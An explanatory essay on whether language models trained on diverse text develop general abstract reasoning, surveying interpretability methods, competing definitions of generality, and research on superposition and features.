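# Whether general abstract reasoning can emerge in language models that learn many unrelated abstractions

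## What a language model learns and how its inner workings are studied

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Its training text covers almost everything people write down, from grammar exercises to tax law, and the network learns skills that look unrelated. It can continue a sonnet in metre and rhyme, add 36 and 59, or read a few lines of nonsense syllables arranged by an invented rule and complete the next line. Researchers disagree about whether these skills use one ability or separate abilities within the same network. Some expect this kind of training to produce a general capacity for abstract reasoning, others expect a large stock of narrow methods, and many positions lie in between.

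Outputs alone rarely show how a network reached its answer, because a correct answer of 95 looks the same whatever method produced it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studying the network's internal computations, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At every position in a text the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's weights (its billions of tunable numbers) so that this token becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

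$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Grammar, arithmetic and law appear nowhere in the formula. They come in through the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, treats each document as a dataset in which every token is a label for the context before it. On that view a page of case law amounts to several hundred small exercises in case law.

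The training text varies widely. Four models in that family learned from the same 22 trillion tokens, which include court opinions, patents, biomedical papers, philosophy papers, proceedings of the European Parliament, chat logs from Ubuntu users, source code, and text in 17 languages besides English. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open project, used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories.

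In an ordinary ("dense") model, every weight takes part in processing every token, so an update that improves predictions about patents changes the same numbers that the network uses for poems. The model also has no room to store the text word for word. The 32-billion-weight model in the K2-Horizon family, for example, was trained on more than 600 tokens for each of its weights. It has to learn regularities that improve its predictions across many texts. This pushes the model towards abstraction but doesn't determine which kind, because $L$ falls whether the model learns one regularity that holds in every subject or ten thousand that each hold in one narrow area.

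The largest current models are often "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of the weights. The 375-billion-weight flagship model in *K2-Horizon* picks 8 of 192 expert blocks per token in most layers, so text on different subjects could in principle use different weights, although the attention weights and one further expert per layer still process every token. The training text is also no longer a plain sample of human writing. About 10 trillion of the tokens in that project are synthetic, so if a model trained on them reasons well, its reasoning can't be attributed to ordinary prose alone. The synthetic text includes worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, and texts that another model wrote to display one of 47 modes of reasoning, such as counterfactual or game-theoretic reasoning.

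### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (5,120 in the 32-billion-weight model just mentioned). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (64 in that model), each with two kinds of parts.

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier one, measures how well they match, and copies over a blend of "values" from the positions that match best. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The model has 64 heads in each of its 64 layers, or 4,096 in total. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at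 each position separately.

Each head and MLP block reads from a running vector at its position and adds its output to that vector. This running total, called the residual stream, lets a head in layer 40 use something an MLP block wrote in layer 5. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

### An abstraction made of nonsense

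An abstraction is a representation that stays the same while the particulars it applies to change. For example, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe" on successive lines, with the last token of the third line missing. Each line follows the pattern ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, so the correct continuation is "ks". Under the pattern ABB, the third token repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe".

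The tokens are deliberately random so that word associations learned in training don't help the model. The three lines share only an arrangement, in which "iac", "ptest" and "ks" each fill the role A. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right token 95% of the time. Psychologists had earlier used similar patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is simple. Passing it shows that a network can handle sameness between tokens, which is less than reasoning about tax law requires.

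The model picks up the task from the two complete lines alone, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, whether the model learns a new rule from the examples or only uses them to select a procedure it had already learned in training.

### Reasoning in writing

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token because it has a fixed number of layers. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a result from one pass through the layers is available to all later passes.

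Current reasoning models go through a further stage of training that improves the chains of text they generate. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make chains of text that tend to end in success more likely. Nobody supplies the correct next token any more. *K2-Horizon* trained five copies of its flagship model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when to abstain). It then merged the copies' weights into one model in a few minutes and kept most of each copy's gains. The five skills could be learned apart and combined quickly, which fits fairly well with the view that they are separate abilities. But all five copies started from the same network, and may mostly have learned to make better use of what that network had already learned.

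A model's description of its own method can also be wrong, so finding out how it reached an answer requires examining its internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In its internal activity, they instead found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

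### Features and circuits

The basic unit of description is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its internal activity. If the residual stream at some position holds 5,120 numbers, they mark a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and projecting that point onto a feature's direction gives the feature's strength. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists "this text is Python code" as an example of a feature. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, the storing of more features than the network has dimensions. To work around this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable network with 30 million features to imitate the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

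A circuit is the subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that produces a given behaviour. One much-studied circuit consists of the heads that together make "Mary" more probable than "John" as the next word after "John and Mary went to the shops, then John gave the milk to". According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers first defined circuits as connections between features, and later work extended the term to connections between whole components such as heads.

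### From finding something to showing that the network uses it

A direction in a model's activity can be strong for ABA prompts and weak for ABB prompts even if the model doesn't use it to solve the task. The direction could be a by-product that no later layer uses, or it could be correlated with something else that the model does use.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a probe, a simple classifier used to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that, after some preprocessing, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A model can still output a falsehood when its middle layers hold the information that would have corrected it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes this gap between holding information and using it for unstated practical constraints, and *Represented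 but Ignored* (2026) does so for tone of voice in models that process speech.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its internal activity. Patching does this by copying activity from one run of the model into another and checking what changes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an example. One prompt states that the linguist will see the student and ends with "the student will be seen by the", leaving the model to supply the next word. A second prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its activity, runs the second and notes the normal answer, then runs the second again while overwriting one piece of its activity with the stored piece. If the answer changes from "actor" to "linguist", the copied piece carried the information the model used to choose its answer.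 The piece that changes the answer is at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

Researchers often grade the result instead of just counting flips. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, uses

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

where $D$ is the model's preference for one answer over the other (a difference between their scores before the network turns them into probabilities). $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it moves the preference all the way to that of the donor run. When that study does count flips, it ignores those in which the two candidate answers together hold less than 30% of the probability, since a patch that merely wrecks the model can also change its answer.

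For the ABA pattern, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts. One prompt contains "iac ilege iac" and ends with "ks ixe". Its partner follows the ABB pattern, containing "ilege iac iac" and ending with "ixe ks". The third token of the example is "iac" in both prompts, but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. The correct answer to both is "ks". They then copied the activity at that third token from the second prompt into the first. If this activity encodes only the token, the copying should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the first prompt should be treated as ABB, and the answer should move towards "ixe", which is not the right answer to either prompt. In early layers the patches had this second effect, which is hard to explain as the copying of a word or an answer.

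Patching also gives evidence about how in-context learning works. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* copied activity between runs with different numbers of examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. The weights already contained the machinery for following the rule before the model saw any examples, so in this case the examples seem to activate that machinery more than they teach the rule.

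In ablation, researchers switch off part of a model and see what fails. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads in a Llama model by their patching scores and removed them, starting with the highest. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-ranked heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to do similar damage. Without this control, the result would mean little, because any network breaks if enough of it is removed.

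These methods can also show when a model gets the right answer without the intended reasoning. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. In one version of the training data, half the tokens filled only role A and the other half only role B, so a model could recognise the rule from the kind of token in third place, without comparing tokens. Those models had near-perfect scores on new sequences of the same kind. But when Li and Webb swapped the internal activity for role A with that for role B, the answer almost never flipped, whereas it flipped 98% of the time in models whose training tokens could fill either role.

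Most intervention experiments change one part of a model at a time, so they miss what happens when two parts change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this can hide for one mathematical family of possible mechanisms. With the simplest (affine) connections between the patched sites, single-site patching can't detect 30.0% of the family's dimensions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. Feature-based work has limited coverage: Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of their interventions also needed several times the normal strength of a feature before the output changed. A circuit from such a study is decent evidence that a mechanism exists and has some effect, but much weaker evidence of how often the model relies on it or what else is running alongside it.

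## What would count as general abstract reasoning

Abstract reasoning means drawing conclusions from the roles things play and how they relate, regardless of what those things are. The ABA puzzles require a small amount of it. Most of the disagreement is about the word "general", which researchers use in at least four ways. A system can be general in one of these ways and fail badly in another, so two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model's reasoning is general.

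### Four meanings of "general"

The plainest meaning is breadth: the system succeeds at many tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend a version of this. Suppose tasks come up according to some probability distribution $Q$, and $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is then its expected score:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

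By design, the formula assumes nothing about how the model works. Dhar and colleagues think an inner property called intelligence adds nothing to what the scores already show. They admit that an average can hide differences between models. A model that fails only the easiest tasks may tie with one that fails only the hardest, so they would also measure how success falls as tasks get harder. The choice of $Q$ is a larger worry, because a model may do very well on the tasks people usually set and be useless on any others.

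A system can also be general because one mechanism serves many tasks. Someone who understands "greater than" can use it to compare prices, rank tennis players or order pottery by age. A network could do all three with one circuit or with a separate circuit for each. The two networks might score the same, but ablation would distinguish them, because switching off a shared circuit would damage performance on all three tasks.

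Recombination is the separate ability to combine skills without having practised them together. A system that can reverse a list and can drop the first item of a list should be able to reverse a list and then drop its first item. This doesn't require a shared mechanism. The system can use two narrow methods, as long as it can feed the output of one into the other.

The fourth meaning concerns learning. Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a builder can buy skill, either by writing the solution into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's measure is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages of the full formula, each task contributes

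$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

$GD$ is generalization difficulty, roughly how far a good solution goes beyond the simplest one that fits the training examples. $P$ is priors, the part of the solution that was in the system from the start, and $E$ is experience, the relevant information the system received while learning. These quantities depend on the length of the shortest program that performs a task, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing scores.

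The denominator is especially hard to estimate for language models, because they train on trillions of tokens and a puzzle that looks new may closely resemble something in that data. Whether this training counts as a prior or as experience, it lowers the model's credit for solving the puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, also questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

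### The mathematician and the calculators

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter standard, based on shared mechanisms as well as quick learning. They start from complexity science, where a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of a system that still predicts its behavior. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. They call such a description a coarse-graining. It resembles an abstraction because it stays the same while many small details vary.

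Physicists can use a coarse-graining that the water knows nothing about. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues ask for more: the network itself must have formed the summary and must use it to do the task. They hold that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same kind leads to a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
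- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, like water freezing, brings about such a reorganization.
- Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or more efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- Generalization: capabilities that arise from one task can solve different tasks.

Because the compression condition says "at least some", a network that had found a compact way to represent chess positions, and could do nothing else, might satisfy it. Krakauer and colleagues would call that an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. They add that people often connect these coarse-grainings by analogy, so that a small change to an old idea solves a new problem. Their main example is the inverse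 square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics.

A calculator contains several efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot relate one method to another or turn a rule into a new rule. They argue that a gifted mathematician is more than a vast collection of calculators, and is usually rather poor at calculation. The mathematician explains more and more with a modest set of ideas ("more with less"), whereas the collection needs another part for each new thing it does ("more with more"). They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven.

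Krakauer and colleagues also point to people's ability to learn a rule from instructions. Monkeys and humans can both learn two sets of arbitrary symbol pairs by trial and error, and activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, comes to reflect which set is in use. When a human hears the rule in words, the activity becomes organized in the same way within minutes. They write that nobody has demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model. The examples in an ABA prompt seem mostly to activate mechanisms the model already has, but it isn't clear how much more a spoken instruction does in a person who already knows what a rule is.

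### Is efficiency part of generality?

Krakauer and colleagues include low energy use in their idea of intelligence and count the energy consumption of language models against them. This seems to confuse energy efficiency with generality. A pocket calculator uses almost no power but does only arithmetic, while a slow, wasteful machine that could eventually solve any problem would be as general as possible. If engineers moved a network onto chips that draw half the power, its circuits and answers would stay the same, so its reasoning would be no more general. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system uses information, and treats energy and computing time separately.

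Efficiency with information is harder to separate from generality. Three examples of an unfamiliar task are compatible with countless rules, so a system that usually picks the right one must rely on something it brings from elsewhere. Compression is also connected to generality, since one "greater than" circuit shared across thirty uses takes up less room than thirty separate circuits and may also work for a thirty-first use. But the connection is loose, because a set of narrow methods can be compressed too, and a network with many duplicate circuits can still handle new problems. The criterion should probably require a system to reuse and modify its ideas, but not to do so with few resources.

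Kilov (2026) makes a different objection in *Emergence is Overrated*, which is that most human thinking would fail the test. Kilov cites a study by Gick and Holyoak in which people read a story about a general who splits up an army and sends small groups along separate roads to converge on a fortress. The researchers then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one of the experiments, only 3 of 15 people found this solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant. Expertise is often narrow as well. More expert bridge players had more trouble adapting to arbitrary changes in the rules, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

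Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialized modules with no unifying principles, should count as generally intelligent if people do. The evidence is good against any standard that requires people to find deep analogies all the time, but weaker against the view that people have general methods. In another of the tumour experiments, everyone solved the problem after a hint to use the story, so noticing the analogy seems to have been much harder than applying it. Kilov also grants that some scientific unifications are real cases of what Krakauer and colleagues describe. The bridge player also had to learn bridge, using a mind that could have learned accountancy instead, while the archipelago as Kilov describes it did not have to learn its skills.

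### Emergence as a sudden jump

Research on language models usually uses "emergence" in a different sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues (2022), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, Wei and colleagues took their general definition (quantitative changes that produce qualitative ones) from the physicist Philip Anderson's article "More Is Different", which Krakauer and colleagues also appeal to. But Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to the new high-level variables that describe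 the system, and for them a jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, smoother measures, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, can improve steadily over the same range of model sizes. In a simplified example, if a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^4$. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of $p$ of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. The improvement is still large, but the per-digit figures suggest that even the smallest model has some ability to add.

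The argument doesn't explain away every reported jump, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how widely it applies. It has limited bearing on generality, because a model could suddenly acquire a method that works only for addition, or acquire a general method so gradually that no graph shows a jump. Krakauer and colleagues compare sudden success to a computer program that starts working when someone adds the last missing loop, where the output changes abruptly but the program hasn't reorganized itself.

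### The dispute over "abstract reasoner"

Two studies of similar tests show how much the definition of abstract reasoning affects whether a model counts as having it. Gendron, Bao and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* as finding a general pattern in a few examples and applying it to a new case. They turned several visual and symbolic puzzles into text. In one, called ACRE, the model reads which objects were present when a light went on and must decide whether another object would turn it on or leave it off, or whether there isn't enough evidence to tell. In another, called RAVEN, the model reads descriptions of eight geometric figures and picks the ninth from eight options.

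The scores were mostly poor, though newer models have since scored much higher on puzzles of this kind. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 27% on the text version of ACRE, where guessing among the three answers gives 33%. The far smaller GPT-2 got 37%, apparently because it kept to plausible answer words. GPT-4 got 70% on RAVEN, where guessing gives 12.5%, but Gendron and colleagues suspected that its training data included versions of this long-established test. When they asked models to write a program for the rule, nearly all the programs ran, but most gave wrong answers. They concluded that the models understood the request but failed to recognize the pattern.

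Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated some of these tests on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and also found low scores. They then trained only its embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and left the attention heads and MLP blocks unchanged. The model's scores on the text versions of ACRE and RAVEN rose to near-perfect. Its scores on ARC, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles, stayed low, which they attributed to ARC's difficulty and long inputs. They also connected the frozen model to an image encoder trained from scratch. Given images of the separate objects, this system scored 95.5% on the standard ACRE test, compared with 26.4% for the frozen model given captions.

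They think the model already had much of the ability but received inputs in the wrong format. They compare it to older AI systems built on explicit symbolic rules. A system built to run rules written in the programming language Prolog can't run rules written in Python, yet most people would call it abstract and say that it reasons. They also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connects it to different sensors and controls. Richer systems fit their surroundings more closely, so such swaps are harder. On this view, instant success in an unfamiliar format is a strange requirement for humanlike intelligence, since a thermostat is better at it than people are, though it is a reasonable requirement for a product.

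Yun and colleagues tuned the embedding layer on RAVEN puzzles with a single figure, then moved to layouts with several figures. After that preparation, 80 examples of a new layout worked about as well as the full set of 8,000 did without it. But when they repeated the preparation with shuffled answers, so that there was no rule to learn, the benefit was nearly as large. The tuned embeddings mostly carried over familiarity with the puzzles' vocabulary, and very little of their logic.

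Crediting the untouched parts of the model is also a problem, because training an embedding layer can extract a good deal from a network that has learned nothing. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input embeddings of small transformers and left the inner weights random. The networks scored 100% on three of four tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, looking up a value in a long list, and checking whether brackets balance. On the fourth, addition that wraps around at 199, they failed completely on new cases until the researchers also trained the output layer. Yun and colleagues report no comparison with a random network, and they acknowledge that the tuned layer may do some task-specific processing.

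In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) attached small trainable input and output layers to a frozen slice of Gemma 4 31B, a text-trained model from Google, and to frozen random networks. The slice of Gemma got 18% of bits wrong when copying bit strings, compared with about 30% for the random networks. In binary addition, the error rates were 21% and 38%. With a single layer of Gemma, a simulated robot succeeded at moving cubes in 60% of attempts, compared with about 1% for a randomly initialized version of that layer. These experiments are small, and success fell to zero in one of the three robot runs with the trained layer. Still, they make it likely that training on text leaves something reusable in the frozen weights.

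Gendron and colleagues' case is strongest on breadth, at least for the models of 2023, which failed at most of these tasks. The tuning result doesn't overturn that, because each task needed its own embedding layer. It is more relevant to whether one mechanism serves many tasks, since the same frozen blocks handled them all. But those blocks could contain many narrow methods, with each embedding layer directing the input to a different one, and success rates alone can't rule this out.

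Both studies are evidence against the models learning from little experience, because a few examples in the prompt weren't enough and the tuning used thousands.

Gendron and colleagues also tested recombination by training Llama 2 on RAVEN puzzles with one figure and then giving it puzzles with two or four. The shapes and colours were familiar, and the rules were combinations of those for single figures. Accuracy fell from 98% to 54% with two figures and 56% with four. Their description of this as a lack of generalization seems too harsh, because the untrained model had scored 0% and 7% on the same puzzles. But in a version that used symbols instead of sentences, the two-figure score was only 8.5%, so whatever the model had learned to combine depended heavily on the format.

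### A lookup machine and a network of 1,000 solvers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. Up to that length, it could converse as well as a person. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence, because the people who wrote the table did all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Chollet similarly argues that a table of stored answers can reach high skill without any ability to generalize.

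On breadth alone the machine is superbly general. It has no coarse-grainings, combines nothing and learns nothing.

A defender of behavioural tests can reply that nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of 20 tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction make sense, the table would be far too large to build. A real system that converses well must therefore produce its replies by some shorter method, so its behaviour is evidence about its inner workings. This is a good reply to Block's machine, but it doesn't establish what the shorter method is. It could be a large collection of narrow methods, which would still be far smaller than a table of every conversation.

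A network could consist of 1,000 perfect solvers, each for one task, and a switch that sends each input to the right solver. This is very nearly the assemblage of calculators that Krakauer and colleagues had in mind. Tested on those 1,000 tasks, the network has an expected score of 1 by the formula of Dhar and colleagues. If $Q$ instead covers a million equally likely tasks, including those 1,000, and the network fails all the others, its expected score is 0.001.

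What the network needs depends largely on the task. If the task is an old one in new words, such as ranking ceramics by age when the network has a solver for ranking players by points, the network has to get the input to that solver in a form it accepts. The tuned embeddings of Yun and colleagues may do something like this. If the task is to reverse a list and then sort part of it, the switch that selects solvers has to chain two of them, because picking a single one will fail. If the task calls for a method that none of the solvers contains, the network needs a way to build one, and its description includes no such mechanism.

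A switch that treated pottery and tennis as the same ordering problem would be responding to relations among things regardless of what the things were, which is a good part of what abstract reasoning means. If it could also chain solvers in new sequences, the network would have a general method, located in the switch, however narrow the solvers were. The switch is therefore a natural place to look for generality in a real model, if researchers can find anything that corresponds to it.

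### Three hypotheses and what they predict

The disagreement is between three hypotheses about what training produces. A model may contain many narrow methods and little else. It may contain general methods, each used across tasks with the same structure. Or it may contain a mixture, such as shared circuits for matching and copying, with narrow methods that prepare their input or complete their output. The hypotheses make different predictions about a model's internals, its behaviour on new tasks, transfer (improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another) and its mistakes.

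| Hypothesis | Internal parts | New tasks | Transfer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many narrow methods | Tasks with the same structure use different circuits, and ablating one circuit harms few tasks | Success close to the training tasks, with a sharp drop beyond them | Little, except where tasks share vocabulary or format | Peculiar to each task, and sensitive to wording and to the range of the numbers |
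| Shared general methods | Tasks with the same structure use the same circuits, and activity patched from one task works in another | Success with unfamiliar content and rules, declining gradually as problems get longer | Broad, even between tasks that look nothing alike | Similar across tasks, and dependent on the number of steps and relations |
| A mixture | Some circuits serve many tasks and others serve one | Success where the shared circuits and the available narrow methods together cover the task | Uneven: strong between some pairs of tasks and absent between others | Of both sorts, including a correct rule applied to a misread input |

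Evidence from a single column can mislead. All tasks in English presumably share circuits that read the input, so overlap between two tasks is stronger evidence if the shared circuits handle the relation that the tasks depend on. Tests of transfer need a control like the shuffled answers of Yun and colleagues, because a model may improve on a new task through practice with its vocabulary rather than its rule. Failure on a new task is also ambiguous, because a model with a general method may still misread an unfamiliar format.

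The mixture hypothesis is probably the easiest of the three to believe. It is probably also the hardest to refute, because almost any pattern of results fits some mixture. To be testable, it has to specify which steps of which tasks use shared circuits and predict what will fail when someone switches those circuits off.

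## How one network can hold many unrelated abstractions

All three hypotheses assume that one network can hold a great many abstractions, which isn't obvious. The residual stream of a large model holds a few thousand numbers at each position, while the training text mentions millions of people, places, rules and ideas. The leading explanation of how they fit is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data.

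### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, a vector of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the text. The network's activity is the sum

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

A later layer can read feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$:

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$. If all the directions were perpendicular, there would be no interference, but a 4,096-dimensional space can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

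Far more directions fit if small overlaps are acceptable. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4,096, and a typical coordinate of a random direction is about 1/64. Any direction can serve as an axis, so two random directions also overlap by about 1/64, which puts them roughly 89 degrees apart. Much larger overlaps are very rare, because the chance that two random directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. About $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions can therefore coexist without any pair exceeding that overlap. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is more than $10^{17}$ directions. Doubling $d$ squares the number, which is the exponential growth that *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes for transformers.

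### Why only a few features can be active at once

Interference grows with the number of active features. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, each shifts the reading up or down by about 1/64. These shifts partly cancel, so the total is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 50 active features the reading is off by about 0.11, and with 1,000 it is off by about 0.5.

Suppose a later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a feature is present. With 50 active features, an absent feature has about a three-in-a-million chance of reading above 0.5, so a network with a million features would produce about three false positives at a time. With 1,000 active features, it would produce more than 150,000. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one piece of text involves only a tiny fraction of the features. This is plausible for language, since a sentence about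 tax law rarely involves chess openings or the boiling point of ethanol.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses nearly the same calculation to predict how small networks behave when they must store 10,000 features with about 50 active at once. In its model, the variance of the interference is the number of active features times their average squared strength times an average squared overlap of about $1/d$.

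The estimate relies on the shifts cancelling. If all 50 had the same sign, they would add up to 50/64, or 0.78, which is enough to make an absent feature look present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a network must be to rule out such errors for every combination of $k$ active features. If the next layer reads the features by projection, the width has to grow nearly as fast as $k^2$. If it uses a more elaborate, nonlinear method, the width only has to grow in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With either method, the number of stored features can be exponential in the width, so the number of abstractions a network can use at once is more tightly limited than the number it can store.

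### What training improves on

Trained networks can do better than random directions, partly because they can filter out weak readings, for example with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example with two features and a single number to store them in. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 cases. Reserving the number for one feature would lose the other every time it appeared, or once in 100 cases. The nonlinear step is essential, because the best purely linear reading leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

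Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

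In experiments by Guo and colleagues, narrow networks gave some features a proper direction and barely represented others, even when all were equally common. When some features were more common, those were more likely to get a direction. Wider networks represented every feature, and the width needed to do so grew roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

Real features aren't independent, which affects how a network should place them. Features that seldom occur together can overlap with little interference. Some overlap may even help when features often occur together, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports an arrangement of month-related features that matches how often they are active together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found meaningful overlaps between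 related features, using a fairly small set that could be checked against human ratings. Such overlap might let a network apply to April some of what it learns about March, but this would be a modest form of generalization that depends on the two already being similar.

### Features in real models

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but they have to find them in a language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. It used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the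 variance in the model's activity. If the layer had 4,096 dimensions (Anthropic has not published the figure) and the entries had equal strength and random directions, 300 active features would disturb a reading by about 0.27 of one feature's strength. That much interference is substantial but workable, particularly with some filtering.

The best-known feature in the dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers built the dictionary from text alone. It responds more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the feature more than a passive correlate. They also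 describe a feature for eyes, found in other work, that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

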